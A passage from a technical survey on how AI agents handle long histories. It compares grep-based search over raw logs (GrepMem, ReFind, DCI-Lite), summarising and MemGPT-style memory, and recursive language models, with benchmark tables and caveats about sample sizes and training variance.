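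These results agree with AMA-Bench that compressing agent logs loses details that later questions need, but they do not show that an agent should always receive raw passages from a fixed search. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) compared eight memory systems on five kinds of task, from single questions to long agent tasks. An agent that used tools to keep and search its own plain text files ranked best overall.

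## GrepMem: letting the model search the full record

Most of the retrieval systems described so far search once or twice, and the backbone then has to answer from the results. Another approach keeps the whole record in storage and gives the model a search tool that it can use repeatedly until it has what it needs. No detail gets lost in a summary, and each search can use names found by the previous one.

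### A two-hop question, one search at a time

Many of these systems use grep, a command-line program from the 1970s that returns every line of a text matching a pattern. The pattern can be a word or a regular expression, in which `.*` stands for any run of characters. With grep, a model could answer the shipping clerk's question about Amira's late parcel like this:

- It searches for `Amira.*parcel`, which matches any line with "Amira" followed by "parcel". One result says that the parcel is aboard the Corvina.
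- It searches for `Corvina`. One result is the rudder message.
- It now has both facts and can answer.

Suppose the parcel later moved to the Halcyon. A message saying "Amira's parcel is now on the Halcyon" would also match the first pattern, and since grep returns every match, the model would see both ships. If the message instead said "her box is on the Halcyon now", the search would miss it.

### What the extra searches are worth

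In *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ReFind, which lets a model run up to four BM25 searches over unaltered chat messages. Each result comes with its neighbouring messages. ReFind also favours sessions with several matches, can restrict a search to certain dates and skips sessions the model has already seen. These are GPT-5-mini's scores on questions from LongMemEval:

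| Version | Histories of about 115,000 tokens | Histories of about 500,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ReFind, up to four searches | 93.2% | 89.3% |
| ReFind, one search | 84.7% | 68.9% |
| Basic BM25, up to four searches | 78.7% | 82.2% |

Extra searches seem to matter more in longer histories, but the right-hand column covers only 15 questions, so the 20-point gap is a difference of about three questions. On the shorter histories, four basic searches did worse than a single search with ReFind's additions. Removing the neighbouring messages lowered scores the most there, probably because a line of chat often makes little sense alone.

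Searching again doesn't help if the first result is out of date, as in the compass example. On MemoryAgentBench's multi-hop questions about replaced facts, ReFind with GPT-4o-mini scored 8.8%, and even that may be too high for a fair comparison with the published scores Li and colleagues cite. Those scores come from 100 questions on the longest list, while Li and colleagues used 400 questions, which suggests that they included the shorter, easier lists.

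### How GrepMem works

GrepMem, which Yang and colleagues at the University of Southern California published in November 2026, applies the same idea to an agent's own history. Software appends every message, tool call and result to a plain text file and never edits it. When the agent's prompt nears its 32,768-token limit, the model writes a summary, and the prompt restarts with only the instructions, the task and that summary. From then on, the model can search the file with grep. It gets up to ten matches at a time, oldest first, or just a count of the matching lines.

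In one example, an agent is researching a Georgian composer. Its summary records the number of the document that describes the composer and notes that the birth year and conservatory still need checking. Searching for that number brings back the original lines, which contain facts the summary had lost: the composer was born in Tbilisi in 1931 and studied until 1954.

Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, separately under GrepMem and four other ways of managing its context. They rewarded the model for correct answers but not for individual searches or summaries. Of the other four methods, one keeps everything and stops when the window is full, one summarises, one hides old tool outputs, and one imitates MemGPT, with a notepad, an archive and a search over past messages.

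| Method | Research, before training | Research, after | AMA-Bench, log in a file | AMA-Bench, log in pieces | KV Store | Log Triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when full | 0.0 | 0.2 | 38.3 | 26.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Summarise | 45.2 | 38.1 | 45.5 | 45.2 | 13.9 | 6.6 |
| Hide old outputs | 18.6 | 34.8 | 44.5 | 44.9 | 20.7 | 6.6 |
| MemGPT-style | 34.4 | 39.9 | 46.4 | 45.4 | 99.9 | 50.0 |
| GrepMem | 40.9 | 46.9 | 46.3 | 46.1 | 97.4 | 95.3 |

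All figures are percentages, and the last four columns are scores after training.

### Exact recall on ContextBench

The last two columns come from ContextBench, which Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Context Language Models*. In KV Store, the model receives thousands of records, each with a key and 24 random words, and must later reproduce specific records exactly. In Log Triage, it receives lines from a service log and answers questions such as how many errors came from the billing service. Yang and colleagues used streams of 33,000 to 968,000 tokens.

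GrepMem scored 95–97%, while the methods that discard detail scored at most 21%. But no summary could preserve thousands of random word strings, so the low scores are weak evidence of how well those methods would handle ordinary text. Those methods also had no separate place to store the records, whereas in Shao and colleagues' test of summarising, the model could save the records to files first.

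MemGPT's method also keeps every message and did slightly better than GrepMem on KV Store. It got only half of the Log Triage questions right, probably because its search finds whole batches of log lines and can't count the individual lines that meet a condition. Training raised GrepMem's Log Triage score from 75.0% to 95.3%, but 15% of the training data consisted of similar streams.

ContextBench is designed to require no reasoning, and it is easy for stronger models. Shao and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 a different tool, which let it edit its own prompt like a file, and it scored between 94% and 100% on all four tasks before any tuning. A current model with a million-token window could also fit most of these streams in full, but Yang and colleagues did not test one.

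### Research questions and agent logs

The research task is a better test of multi-step reasoning. The agent gets three difficult questions at once and has to search 100,000 documents, summarising its progress 25 to 27 times. After training, GrepMem beat summarising by 8.8 points.

Much of that lead comes from the summarising model getting worse during training. Before training, it scored 45.2%, 4.3 points more than GrepMem. Its score was 42.9% at the second-to-last checkpoint and 38.1% at the last. GrepMem's trained score is only 1.7 points above the summarising model's untrained score. Yang and colleagues trained each method only once, and scores changed by several points between checkpoints, so the true advantage could be quite small.

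On AMA-Bench's agent logs, the four methods that can continue past a full window nearly tied. That is unsurprising when the log was in a file, since every method could search it. When the log arrived in pieces, GrepMem led summarising by only 0.9 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that many of these questions concern causes and changes, which a summary can preserve. However, GrepMem also had no significant lead on questions that required recalling particular events. Even with a searchable log, all four methods got more than half of the questions wrong, so a model this small may have struggled mainly to use what it found.

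GrepMem's token use was modest in most tests. It processed 1.22 million tokens per research session, compared with 1.15 million for summarising and 1.97 million for the MemGPT-style method. On ContextBench, it used 19% more tokens than summarising but less than a third as many as the MemGPT-style method. The exception was AMA-Bench with logs in pieces, where the model searched about 19 times per log and used 2.3 times as many tokens as summarising for that gain of 0.9 points.

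### One search agent, five kinds of task

*Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* tested a search agent called DCI-Lite on a wider range of work. DCI-Lite keeps the raw text and lets the model search it with grep and read passages around the matches. It had the best average rank among ten systems, most of which used Qwen3-32B. These are its scores next to those of its two closest rivals without a search agent:

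| Benchmark | DCI-Lite | Full context | HippoRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 45.0 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| HotpotQA, 9,811 passages | 87.5 | 58.0 | 83.5 |
| AMA-Bench, household logs | 32.2 | 26.9 | 10.9 |
| AMA-Bench, website logs | 37.2 | 43.9 | 28.6 |
| AMA-Bench, database logs | 25.5 | 35.4 | 23.0 |
| MemoryAgentBench, average | 34.5 | 38.0 | 39.0 |
| Household tasks | 41.7 | 46.7 | 40.0 |
| MemoryArena, shopping | 33.3 | 32.8 | 31.7 |
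| MemoryArena, travel | 18.8 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| Average rank | 3.67 | 4.00 | 4.17 |

DCI-Lite's rankings on the nine benchmarks add up to a lead of three places over full context, which scored higher on five of the nine. DCI-Lite's clearest win was on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, where the passages were far too long for the context window. It came last of the ten methods on LoCoMo, whose conversations of about 26,000 tokens fit easily. About 61% of the LoCoMo questions needed material from several places, and a model that reads the whole conversation has all of that material in its context, while a search can miss some of it.

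DCI-Lite did have an advantage on the kind of question the shipping clerk asks. It beat HippoRAG by 11.3 points on HotpotQA questions that named neither of the two things they depended on, but trailed it by 3.1 points on questions that named both.

The same study shows why keeping the text isn't enough if the model can't change the search. PlugMem, a memory system that also keeps the original log, had the answer in its store for 98% of a sample of 60 AMA-Bench questions. Yet it answered only 17–25% of questions correctly on the three sets of logs, because its search returned a short note and the backbone couldn't retrieve more. HippoRAG's extracted facts contained the answer only 10% of the time.

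The researchers then built AutoMEM, which lets the model choose between searching the raw text and querying an index of summaries. It scored 67.3% on LoCoMo, slightly above the best of the other systems, and had the best average rank. So the two approaches can work together, though AutoMEM's developers ran this test themselves. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) compared 12 memory systems on 11 datasets and also found that no system was best everywhere.

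### Recursive Language Models

Grep can find lines that contain "refund", but it can't find lines that sound annoyed. Questions like those in Oolong require a model to interpret every line and then add up the results. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model write programs that do this:

1. Software stores the long input as a variable in a Python session. It tells the model only how long the input is, how it begins and how to access it.
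2. The model writes code to inspect the input, search it or cut it into pieces. The code can also call a language model on any piece, inside a loop if necessary.
3. The software runs the code and shows the model a shortened version of what it printed. Full results stay in variables.
4. The model writes more code until it stores an answer in a variable called Final.

To count the spam in 2,000 phone messages, for instance, the program could send a smaller model 50 messages at a time to label, then count the spam labels itself. No single model call has to process the whole list or keep a running total.

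The recursion depth limits how far this can go. At depth 0, the program can't call a model at all. At depth 1, it can call an ordinary model, and at greater depths the called model can write and run programs too. These are the scores with GPT-5, which used GPT-5-mini for the calls:

| Method | Code questions, up to 4.2M tokens | Web research, 6M–11M | Oolong, 131K | Oolong-Pairs, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
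| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summarising | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on the web research task because the input was too long for it. Every method that kept the text outside the context window and let the model explore it did well on this task, and OpenCode, which used no recursion, did best. Calling a model from the program made a bigger difference on the two counting tasks. In Oolong-Pairs, the answer is a list built from pairs of entries, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the input length. GPT-5 failed almost completely on inputs of 32,000 tokens, an eighth of its context window. The Oolong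 result is less certain because the 12-point difference is only about six of the 50 questions.

The method can also help with long reasoning on short inputs. On LongCoT-mini, a set of problems made of linked subproblems, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% alone and 50.6% as a recursive model. But its mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6%, and it improved in every subject only when given hints on how to divide the problems.

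### A replication with other models

Wang (2026) repeated part of the experiment in *Think, But Don't Overthink* with two open models, using 20 questions per test:

| Test and model | Alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oolong, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Oolong, Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |
| Finding one phrase, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| Finding one phrase, Kimi K2 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

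DeepSeek's large gain on Oolong is misleading. Wang found that in one run where the model scored zero on its own, it had worked out the answers but given them in long explanations that the grader rejected. Kimi's drop suggests that a model already good at reading a long prompt can lose accuracy when it has to write programs instead. At depth 2, DeepSeek sometimes lost track of the text entirely. For example, when asked for the "magic numbers" hidden in the text, it listed the ones from nuclear physics.

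Zhang and colleagues had seen something similar with Qwen3-Coder, whose Oolong score fell from 48% at depth 1 to 26% at depth 2. The model made many more programming errors than GPT-5, and deeper recursion gives those errors more chances to spread. Training may help. After Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,000 successful runs by the larger model, its scores rose by a median of 28%.

### Search terms, software and time

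A model that searches for exact text has to use the right words, and an empty result doesn't help it choose what to try next. This has mattered less than one might expect on the questions tested so far. Li and colleagues replaced ReFind's BM25 with embedding search, and then with a mixture of the two, and neither scored higher than BM25 alone. Names, dates and products are good search terms, and the model can find new ones as it searches.

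*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared grep with embedding search on 116 LongMemEval questions. Grep did better with all ten combinations of model and agent software when the results went straight into the prompt. Some of the grep runs also benefited from embedding search, because one of the agents, Chronos, began every question with 15 passages retrieved that way.

The software around the search mattered about as much as the type of search. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% with grep in Chronos and 76.7% with grep in Claude Code. GPT-5.4's score fell from 93.1% to 55.2% when the software saved the search results to a file that the model had to open. So a comparison of search methods in one agent may not hold in another.

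Repeated search also takes time. ReFind needed about five model calls per question, which is tolerable in a chat. In Wang's replication, DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds to find a phrase when it read the prompt directly, 89 seconds at depth 1, and 344 seconds at depth 2.

Weaker models are worse at searching. When the cross-scenario study replaced Qwen3-32B with a 4-billion-parameter model, DCI-Lite's score on MemoryAgentBench's retrieval questions fell from 60% to 28%, while HippoRAG's fell from 74% to 50%. DCI-Lite was still ahead on HotpotQA, so the effect of using a weaker model depends on how hard it is to write a good query.

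### Why finding cases doesn't produce a rule

In the shipping archive, a model with grep could confirm the unwritten rule about Friday-afternoon parcels by looking up late parcels and comparing their booking times. But it would first have to identify booking time as a possible factor, and a customer's question about a single parcel doesn't point to that. Even a stated rule may go unused, as Liu and colleagues found when a model did not use the user's exact words in its prompt.

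He and colleagues found in *Memory Tax* that writing lessons down in advance can help with this, but not reliably. In the cross-scenario study, a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, succeeded on 46.7% of 60 household tasks in a text simulation without memory. It did no better with DCI-Lite or any of the memory systems, which tended to record what had happened in one attempt instead of a procedure for the next. The researchers then wrote a single page of rules based on expert attempts and put it in every prompt, which raised success to 71.7%. Most of the remaining failures came at points where the right action depended on the state of the room, such as which cupboards were open. Retraining the agent raised its success rate to 86.7%.
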